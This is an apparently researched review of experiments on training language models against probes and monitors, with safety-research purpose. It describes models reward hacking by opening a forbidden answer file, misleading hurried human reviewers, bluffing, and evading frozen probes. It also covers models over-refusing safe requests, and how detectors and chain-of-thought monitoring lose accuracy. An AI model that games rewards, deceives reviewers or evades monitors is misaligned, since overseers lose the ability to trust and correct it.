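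The main weakness is that Gemini both labelled the examples for the probes and graded the final answers, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini consistently labels some kind of false claim as true, the probes learn the same error, training rewards the model for making such claims, and the evaluation counts them as true. The researchers audited labels by hand, which should have exposed gross errors, but the 58% comes from Gemini's grading. A different grader with its own sources would provide a held-out check, as GPT-4.1 did for Binary RAR.

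### Training for honesty through the probe

Libon and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite choices in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They read the activations of the model they were training, passed gradients through the probes, and used no other signal of honesty.

They trained Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model. The examples came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest answers for testing lie detectors, and specifically from cases in which instructions told a model to deceive. At each step, the model wrote new answers and the probe gave every word or word fragment a score z, with positive values indicating dishonesty. The loss for each one was

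max(0, 1 + z)

This is zero only when z is −1 or lower, so activations had to lie clearly on the honest side of the probe's boundary. A KL penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's. After each update, Libon and colleagues ran the labelled examples through the updated model and refitted the probe to the new activations.

They measured honesty with MASK's tests of lying under pressure. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe. Some versions used several probes and counted an output as dishonest if any probe flagged it. These scored 0.70 with nonlinear probes and 0.75 with linear ones. Average scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions stayed close to the original model's.

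The answers changed in line with the scores. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model wrote it, while the trained model objected that the fossil evidence was overwhelming. In other improved answers, the trained model admitted information that the original had concealed. It didn't simply change the subject or produce broken text.

Unlike the evidence for *Features as Rewards*, this evidence is independent of the probe. The test used different situations from the training examples, and a separate judge model scored it. The exact figures are less reliable. With 100 test prompts, each score has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points either way, so the differences between types of probe could be chance. Libon and colleagues also used the MASK score to choose which version of each model to report, picking the most honest one that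 kept at least 95% of its other abilities. Choosing the best of several noisy scores makes the result look somewhat better than it is. This probably doesn't explain all of the large rise from 0.47 to 0.75, but the smaller rise to 0.63 is less certain.

### Why refitting mattered

The same paper's experiments with harmful requests give the clearest comparison between frozen and refitted probes. Training against a frozen probe drove the loss to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The second term of the gradient had moved the activations across the probe's boundary without a matching change in behavior. When Libon and colleagues refitted the probes throughout training, harmfulness fell much further.

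A loss on activations can change a model's behavior because the layers above the probe use the same activations to choose the next word. If the probe is frozen, training can change the activations in a way that satisfies the probe but leaves the output mostly the same. Refitting the probe stops each such change from working after it appears, so the changes that still satisfy the probe are more likely to involve a real change in the answer. This protection is incomplete because Libon and colleagues refitted the probes on the same labelled answers each time, and those answers might not include a new kind of lie that the model developed.

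A low score also doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. After training against harmfulness, the models almost never refused openly. Instead, they often reinterpreted the request as a harmless one or produced broken text. The honesty experiment avoided this, but the loss didn't guarantee that it would.

Fel and colleagues reran the harmfulness experiment and also tested a reward read from a frozen copy of the model. The refitted probe with gradients lowered the harmfulness of two models from about 0.7 to 0.16 and 0.19. The frozen-copy reward lowered it to 0.01 in both, but the models then refused 14–20% of safe requests, compared with 2–10% for the refitted probe. The direction read from the frozen copy stayed the same throughout training, so a fixed detector isn't always easy to evade. In Libon and colleagues' experiment, a fixed detector failed when it read the model being trained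 and passed gradients to it.

The frozen copy doesn't explain the whole improvement. Fel and colleagues got about the same result by reading the current model with gradients blocked and recalculating the direction after each update. They had also changed how they found the direction and how they assigned rewards to words. With much longer training, the frozen-copy reward produced repetitive refusals and moralising that scored well but were unhelpful. This is a weakness of the first term, which lets the text change in any way that improves the score.

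### A penalty next to a task reward

A probe can also discourage one kind of misconduct while another reward specifies the task. Fel and colleagues tested this with Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3.5-9B had to find the target within a stated interval. A file contained the answer, but the model was told not to open it. Opening the file isn't a falsehood, but a log records exactly when it happens, so evasion is easy to measure.

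A correct solution after n attempts earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, and a failure earned 0. With ordinary GRPO, the model learned to cheat by opening the file. The share of attempts in which it did so rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

The penalized version took the highest probe score within each attempt, standardized the scores within a group of 32 attempts, and subtracted up to 0.4 times the result from the reward. Suppose half of a group cheats and the probe separates the two halves perfectly, so cheating attempts score +1 and honest ones −1. With the penalty at full strength, the rewards are:

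| Attempt | Task reward | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and solves it at once | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Solves it honestly on the second try | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0.4 |

An honest solution gets the highest reward, but cheating still gets more than an honest failure. The penalty therefore works best when the model finds honest solutions often enough for training to reinforce them.

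Fel and colleagues compared three ways of reading activations: from the current model without passing gradients through the probe, from the current model with gradients, and from a frozen model. All three nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96–98%. A penalty based on a random direction had no such effect, suggesting that the probe's information mattered. Removing every cheating attempt from the training data worked in only one of three runs. Passing gradients through the probe made the original probe much less accurate, but the log showed that the model had stopped opening the file.

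The effect carried over to chess puzzles, which the model had not trained on and which also came with a forbidden answer file. The original model opened that file 30% of the time and solved 26% of puzzles honestly. After ordinary GRPO on Countdown, it opened the file 99% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training with any of the probe penalties. With the penalties, it solved 48–60% of puzzles honestly when the probe read the current model and 71% when the probe read the frozen one.

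The frozen reader's better chess result is hard to interpret because the reader was Qwen3.6-35B, which is newer and much larger than the model in training, so its size may explain the advantage. In the Countdown task, the target was always the lowest number in the interval, and a model that noticed this could earn the full reward without cheating. A probe penalty might be less effective on a task where the only realistic alternative to cheating is to fail.

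### A near-perfect probe that failed as a reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford University student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested a probe as the only reward on a simpler version of Countdown. A program could check every answer exactly, so they knew the model's true performance throughout.

They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with the program's score as the reward. This raised its accuracy on new problems from 29% to 55%. They then fitted a probe to the activations at the end of the model's reasoning, before it gave its answer. The probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the answer would be correct. Without any further training, using the probe to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

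Next they replaced the program's score with the probe's and trained for 100 steps, once starting from the model already trained with the program and once from the earlier version.

| | Already trained with the program | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score during training | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.47 → 0.99 |
| Program's score during training | 0.57 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.17 |
| Accuracy on new problems | 55.0% → 23.6% | 29.0% → 7.3% |

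The project's headline result is the 25-point fall in the program's score, shown in the first column. That score gives 0.1 for a readable wrong answer, so it understates the drop in accuracy, which was 31 points on new problems.

In the first run, the average scores from the probe and the program were close after 30 steps, at 0.55 and 0.53. By step 60, the probe's average had risen to 0.95 and the program's had fallen to 0.39. In the second run, the scores diverged almost immediately, perhaps because the probe had been trained on a different version of the model.

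Yeung and Ramaswamy trace the failure to writing style. Correct answers in the probe's training data usually had certain stylistic features, and the probe had partly learned to recognise those instead of correct arithmetic. After the second training run, every answer had these features, and their correlation with correctness had fallen from 0.32 to 0.03. The probe's AUROC of 0.98 was measured on the original model's answers, and the probe no longer worked on the trained model's answers.

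They conclude that a probe becomes more dangerous as the policy gets more "gradient access" to it. The phrase can mislead here, because the probe supplied only a reward and no gradients passed through it, so the first term was enough to cause the collapse. The probe read a separate copy of the model, which they reloaded from the latest version each round. A truly frozen copy might not have prevented the collapse, since the misleading features were in the text and would have affected that copy too.

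Adding the exact program back did prevent it. When the reward was the probe's score multiplied by the program's, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. The model's first answers to new problems were then 61.1% accurate, compared with 58.3% when the reward was the program's score alone. The gain wasn't statistically significant in the more cautious of two analyses. The probe was therefore safe to use alongside a better verifier, but added little to it.

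### What separates the successes from the failures

The experiments differ in whose activations the probe reads and how it affects training.

| Experiment | Activations | Gradients through the probe | Refitted | Other signal about the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Features as Rewards* | Frozen copy | No | No | Ratings of legibility and relevance | Fewer hallucinations |
| Libon and colleagues, harmfulness | Current model | Yes | No | None | Harmful answers continued |
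| Libon and colleagues, harmfulness | Current model | Yes | Yes | None | Fewer harmful answers |
| Libon and colleagues, honesty | Current model | Yes | Yes | None | Fewer lies |
| Fel and colleagues, Countdown | Current model | No | No | Exact check of the solution | Cheating nearly stopped |
| Fel and colleagues, Countdown | Current model | Yes | No | Exact check of the solution | Cheating nearly stopped |
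| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Latest saved copy | No | No | None | Accuracy collapsed |

Whether the gradients are blocked doesn't by itself predict the result. Using a frozen probe with gradients failed for Libon and colleagues but stopped the cheating in Countdown. Training with the gradients blocked succeeded for Goodfire but failed at Stanford. The probe's initial accuracy doesn't predict the result either. The Stanford probe had an AUROC of 0.98, while the two probes that supplied Goodfire's rewards had an AUROC of 0.88.

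A better predictor is which honest ways the policy had to earn the reward. Goodfire's policy could always retract a claim it didn't know how to correct. The Countdown model could earn the full reward by permitted means. The small Stanford model had no option to admit failure, and solving more problems was hard for it, so changing how it wrote was probably the easier way to raise its score.

A second reward signal also limits the harm from a probe's errors. In Countdown, the model still had to reach the target, and in the Stanford work the exact program made the same probe harmless. Goodfire's text ratings gave weaker protection because a fluent, relevant correction can still be false, but they prevented some of the degenerate writing that Fel and colleagues saw when a probe was the only reward for a long time.

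These explanations come from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. Goodfire's model had 24 times as many parameters as the Stanford one, and Yeung and Ramaswamy did not repeat their probe-reward runs on a larger model. The tasks, training algorithms and KL penalties also differed. Libon and colleagues ran the strongest controlled comparison, between frozen and refitted probes, but their clearest results are for harmful requests. Fel and colleagues isolated the effect of gradients in Countdown, but the exact task reward there may have hidden a difference that would appear without it.

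None of these experiments on truthfulness varied only which model's activations the probe reads. Goodfire always ran the probe on a frozen copy, so its result doesn't show whether the copy was needed to prevent evasion or whether the option to retract and the text ratings would have been enough.

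## Checking what the model learned and whether the detector still works

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are false, and the detector has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02. It flags 19.6% of answers. After training against the detector, only 6% of answers get flagged. If the detector works as well as before, the share of false answers f satisfies

0.9f + 0.02(1 − f) = 0.06

and f is about 4.5%. But if training changed the TPR, many other values of f fit the same 6%. The table shows four of them, with the FPR still at 0.02.

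| Answers that are false | Detector's TPR | False answers in 200 chosen at random | False answers in 200 unflagged ones | Flagged answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.90 | 9 | 1 | 68% |
| 10% | 0.42 | 20 | 12 | 70% |
| 20% | 0.22 | 40 | 33 | 73% |
| 30% | 0.15 | 60 | 54 | 77% |

In the third row, the model is as inaccurate as before training, and in the fourth it is worse. The detector's output can't distinguish the rows, but a hand check of 200 random answers usually can. A sample that size would typically contain 3 to 15 false answers if the model's error rate is 4.5%, and 29 to 51 if it is 20%. Telling 4.5% from 10% would take a larger sample, because the ranges for those two rates overlap.

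Reviewing only flagged answers is almost useless here, because about 70% of them are false whether or not the detector still works. Reviewing unflagged answers gives the sharpest contrast, because 200 of them would include 1 false answer if the detector still works and 33 if falsehoods stayed at 20%. A random sample also shows how the detector treats true answers. If it contains 40 false answers and the detector flagged 9 of them, the detector's TPR is now about 0.22.

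### What to measure

A model can produce a lower share of falsehoods without becoming more accurate, because it may answer fewer questions. Suppose the original model got 800 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and the trained model gets 45 wrong. The trained model may get the other 955 right, or it may get 500 right and answer "I don't know" to 455. The developer needs to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as shares of all questions. For long answers, this means counting supported and unsupported claims and judging whether the answer addresses the question. Requiring the model to answer every question then shows whether it became more accurate or only learned when to abstain.

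An automatic grader can check far more answers than people can, but it should use a different model and different evidence from the training detector. Meta's evaluation of its fact-checking reward used a different model but still relied on Google Search. Goodfire's evaluation used the same Gemini grader that had labelled the data for its probes. The developer should also grade the original and trained models with the same tool, since two versions of VeriScore gave precision scores almost 37 percentage points apart for the same untrained Llama model.

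The grader doesn't have to be perfect. If it catches 80% of falsehoods and wrongly flags 5% of true answers, it would flag about 17 of 200 answers when 4.5% are false and 40 when 20% are false. The developer can correct for its errors:

share of false answers = (share flagged − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

This correction works only if the TPR and FPR are the grader's rates on the trained model's answers. People need to label some of those answers to measure these rates, because using rates from the original model's answers would repeat the mistake of trusting the training detector.

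The test questions should include subjects and situations that were absent from training, because an average over familiar cases would hide failures on unfamiliar ones. The model in He and colleagues' study met its confidence target almost exactly across eight benchmarks combined, but fell 37 points short on obscure facts. A lie detector caught nearly all the lies a model was instructed to tell, but less than a tenth of those it told spontaneously.

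Testing several checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) shows more than testing only the final model. Rahman and colleagues' science model improved before it collapsed, and one of Bottman and Oblomkov's code-reviewing models looked completely dishonest before it recovered. A growing gap between the detector's estimate and the held-out check is an early sign that the reward has stopped measuring truthfulness.

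Using the held-out check to choose a checkpoint makes the check less independent. Suppose 20 checkpoints all give false answers 10% of the time, and the developer checks 200 new answers from each. The lowest measured falsehood rate will be about 6% by luck alone. The developer can still choose that checkpoint, but should estimate its falsehood rate from a fresh sample.

### When people are the check

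Human reviewers can also become less accurate when they judge a trained model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human judgements. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

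Wen and colleagues used two rewards for the passage task, one learned from judgements of similar arguments and the other from people's general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that human reviewers mostly relied on simple tests.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students to judge the programs. The reviewers had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program, and didn't know which version of the model had produced it. The table compares their judgements of the model's work before and after it was trained.

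| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Reviewers' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. The reviewers in the first row flagged 59% of the model's wrong answers before training (their TPR as detectors) and 35% after it. Their overall error rate after training was above 50%. They used the full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the reviewers weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled reviewers much less often.

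Later work cast doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage and the policy received only its beginning. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so they could reward little except persuasive argument.

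Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they kept the newer model but again withheld part of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts also made a difference.

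They did not repeat the human study, the other passage experiment or the training on programs. So the original results are still good evidence that hurried reviewers can get worse at judging a trained model, but weak evidence that RLHF usually causes this.

Three minutes is also too little time for a good check. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. Reviewers checking a trained model need the full source and enough time to use it. The developer should also include some of the trained model's answers that are already known to be right or wrong, because the reviewers' accuracy may differ from what it was on the original model's answers.

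Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, which did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF, although a similar probe had recognised flawed programs from a deliberately corrupted model with an AUROC of 0.993. The weak result doesn't show that the probe missed lies, because the model may not have represented its wrong answers as wrong, and a lie detector can't be expected to find honest mistakes.

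### Five levels of monitoring

If the original probe stops working, a different one may still read the same information. Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring, ordered by how much of the original probe the developer has to change. The probes at the first two levels are linear, meaning that they compute their scores from a weighted sum of the activations.

| Level | Monitor | What success shows |
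|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The activations still carry the information in the form the probe learned |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer | The information is still easy to read, though its form may have changed |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe on the same layer | The layer still carries the information, perhaps in a form that linear probes can't read |
| 4 | A probe on another layer | The information is readable somewhere in the model |
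| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The text reveals the information, whatever the trained model represents |

If a lie detector fails at level 1 and succeeds at level 2, the developer can replace the probe, but fitting a new one requires correctly labelled answers. If every probe up to level 4 fails, the model may no longer represent the information, or may represent it in a way none of the tested probes can read. Level 5 can still detect a falsehood when the text or outside evidence reveals it.

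The next table shows how well probes worked after training in Fel and colleagues' experiments. The Countdown figures are accuracies, averaged over permitted and forbidden actions, so 0.5 is chance. The other figures are AUROCs.

| Experiment | How the probe affected training | Original probe, before → after | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in Countdown | Gradients through the probe | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
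| Cheating in Countdown | Reward only | 0.98 → 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | Gradients through the probe | 0.87 → 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers | Reward only | 0.87 → 0.84–0.86 | – |
| Sycophancy | Penalty on using the sycophancy direction | 0.98 → 0.93 | 1.00 |

Passing gradients through the original probe caused most of the damage to it, and refitting repaired nearly all of that damage. In a longer run of 400 updates on one model, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes scored 0.83–0.87. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02–0.04, and about as much in a run with no penalty for harmfulness, so level 2 was enough.

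A frozen probe on another layer would not have been a reliable backup. Training used a probe on layer 19, but the original probes on other layers lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. Gradients from the training probe pass back through all the earlier layers, so the probes there were never independent of it.

These tests measured how well probes worked on a fixed set of old texts after the model's weights had changed. Keeping the texts fixed isolates changes in the activations, but it doesn't show whether the probe works on what the trained model now writes. In the Stanford experiment, the probe was nearly perfect on old answers but failed on new ones because the policy's writing had changed. A developer should therefore test each probe on both the original texts and labelled answers from the trained model.

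### What refitting can and cannot repair

Refitting a probe once after training differs from refitting it throughout training. Fel and colleagues studied repeated refitting in a small artificial network. They removed a feature from one layer, then removed it again at regular intervals as training continued.

With refitting every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a linear probe could read, and the probe predicted at least 90% of the feature's variation. With refitting every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe predicted less than 2%, while a nonlinear probe predicted 99%. The network still used the feature, and its accuracy was 80%, close to the best possible. Frequent refitting had moved the information from level 2 to level 3.

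This result comes from a single run of a toy network. A related effect appeared in an image classifier after Fel and colleagues used a method to remove linearly readable information about the background from one layer. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. The harmfulness experiments on language models showed no such effect, even though one version refitted its training probe after every update. Fel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether probes would keep working as well in frontier-scale models and training runs.

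*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, by Jan Wehner and Mario Fritz, tested three groups of probes on a model with 1 billion parameters. The first group was used in training, the second was fitted on separate data and kept out of training, and the third was newly fitted after training. In DPO, the training probes only ranked pairs of answers, while in supervised training on toxic comments, gradients passed through them. The table gives the AUROCs after training.

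| Training | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The probes worked worst after DPO with a text classifier, although no probe had influenced that training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that ranking answers by a probe encourages the model to keep the distinctions the probe detects. The result could also be due to chance, because each condition had only one run and few of the trained models' answers were toxic. Either way, a developer can't assume that a probe still works just because it wasn't used in training.

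In the supervised runs, the training probes lost a little accuracy, and new probes regained it. Wehner and Fritz think much of the loss came from scores falling overall while toxic answers still ranked above harmless ones. In that case, a developer may only need to choose a new threshold, as with the lies in SOLiD that scored just below the old one. Using ten probes did not reduce toxicity more than using one, so Wehner and Fritz see little reason to use several when refitting is possible.

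### A readable truth can accompany a false answer

Keeping a probe accurate doesn't make the model honest. A probe could still read the right answers from Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed logic models, which bluffed almost every time. In Countdown, passing gradients through the probe made it stop working, but the model stopped cheating. A developer who judged these models only by whether a probe worked would have preferred the ones that bluffed.

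Wehner and Fritz acknowledge a similar gap in their results. They can't tell from their tests whether DPO removed toxic reasoning or only changed the output. For falsehoods, the developer needs to measure separately how often the model's answers are false and how well the probe detects false answers. If falsehoods have become rare but the probe no longer works, the model may be safe to use and harder to monitor. A developer whose model still produces many falsehoods can at least find them if the probe works.

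### The dispute over training on monitors

In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes his rule that a developer may train on a model's final output, but never on the method the model used to reach it or on the technique used to study that method. He argues that developers need the technique to discover misbehavior, and that training on it teaches the model to defeat it, so developers can no longer see what is happening where it matters most.

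Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2026 that this is a reason for caution but not for avoiding the research. All training relies on imperfect measures of what developers want, and Nanda sees no basic reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on activations. Some goals may be easier to specify through activations, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model recognising a test. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is a dependable final check yet, because no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough.

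Nanda expects the danger to depend on whether the model has an acceptable way to do well. If it does, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the acceptable behavior is to learn. Otherwise, the probe has to withstand every method of defeating it that training could produce. This fits the contrast between Goodfire's model, which could retract a claim, and the Stanford model, which had no such option.

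Nanda worries more about refitting a probe throughout training than about using a frozen one, because repeated refitting could eventually produce a model that no simple probe can read. This happened in Fel and colleagues' toy network. Yet in Libon and colleagues' experiments, training against a probe reduced harmful answers because the probe was refitted. A developer may therefore have to choose between a frozen probe that changes behavior less and a refitted one that puts future monitoring at greater risk. The language-model results suggest that this risk is small in short training runs, but they provide little evidence about long ones.

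Critics of this position focus on the burden of proof. They expect companies to adopt any technique that appears to solve a problem such as reward hacking, unless someone has shown that it hides the problem. Without a detector kept out of training, nobody would know whether the problem was solved or hidden. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it offers a training platform that can use probes as rewards.

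Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's. Under it, developers may train on a measure of good behavior if they keep other measures for checking the result and don't train on anything remotely similar to them. This permits using a probe in the reward, as long as some checks stay out of training.

It is hard to tell which measures are similar. Two measures can share blind spots from the start, as two fact-checkers do when both rely on the same search results. They can also be accurate at first and then fail together, as the probes on different layers did when gradients passed through one of them. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes had quite different weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). The probes were therefore not copies of one another, but this doesn't show that they would fail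 independently. To find out whether measures fail together, the developer has to train on one and observe how the others change.

### Does a reward wear a probe out too?

Some defenders of training on probes argue that using a probe's output as a reward is safer than passing gradients through the probe. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* first presented a similar separation as a way to keep the model from learning to evade the probe, but later added a correction that if the model happens to take a deceptive action the probe misses, the reward will still reinforce it. Other researchers suspect that this reinforcement could do wider damage than gradients, because behavior that avoids one probe might also avoid similar ones, whereas gradients may defeat only the probe they pass through.

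The evidence is mixed on whether a probe still works after training that uses it only as a reward. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, reward-only training left the original probe nearly as accurate on old texts as before, and it didn't damage other probes more widely than training with gradients through the probe did. But the Stanford probe failed on the policy's new answers even though no gradients had passed through it.

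*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a 2026 essay, points out that training methods could reduce bad behavior and interpretability at very different rates. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments, a reward read from a frozen copy of the model reduced harmful answers more than gradients through a refitted probe did. It also left the original probe much more accurate, but the models refused safe requests more often.

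### What the leading laboratories say

The largest AI companies have discussed this problem mainly for chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning can catch far more misbehavior than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but warns that changes in training may weaken this advantage. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability to monitor reasoning as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy and releases tests for measuring it.

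OpenAI's policy is not to grade chains of thought directly during reinforcement learning, because a model might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. In 2026 the company disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy and expects that enough grading of this kind would do harm.

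*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, agrees that OpenAI's evidence rules out a very large, easily measured effect, but argues that the evidence is also compatible with serious damage. The reasoning's influence on the grader might have been too weak for OpenAI's tests to detect, yet strong enough to make the trained model harder to monitor.

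In a similar accident, Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It was at least the company's second independent incident of this kind. Redwood Research considers the failure harmful in itself because it reduces confidence that the model's reasoning still reveals an intent to misbehave.

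Both companies trained on a measure they had meant to keep separate, so a written policy is not enough to satisfy Kokotajlo's rule. A developer also has to record what each grader receives and search the training runs for leaks. OpenAI found its accidents only after it built an automated system to look for them, and by then the affected models were already in use.
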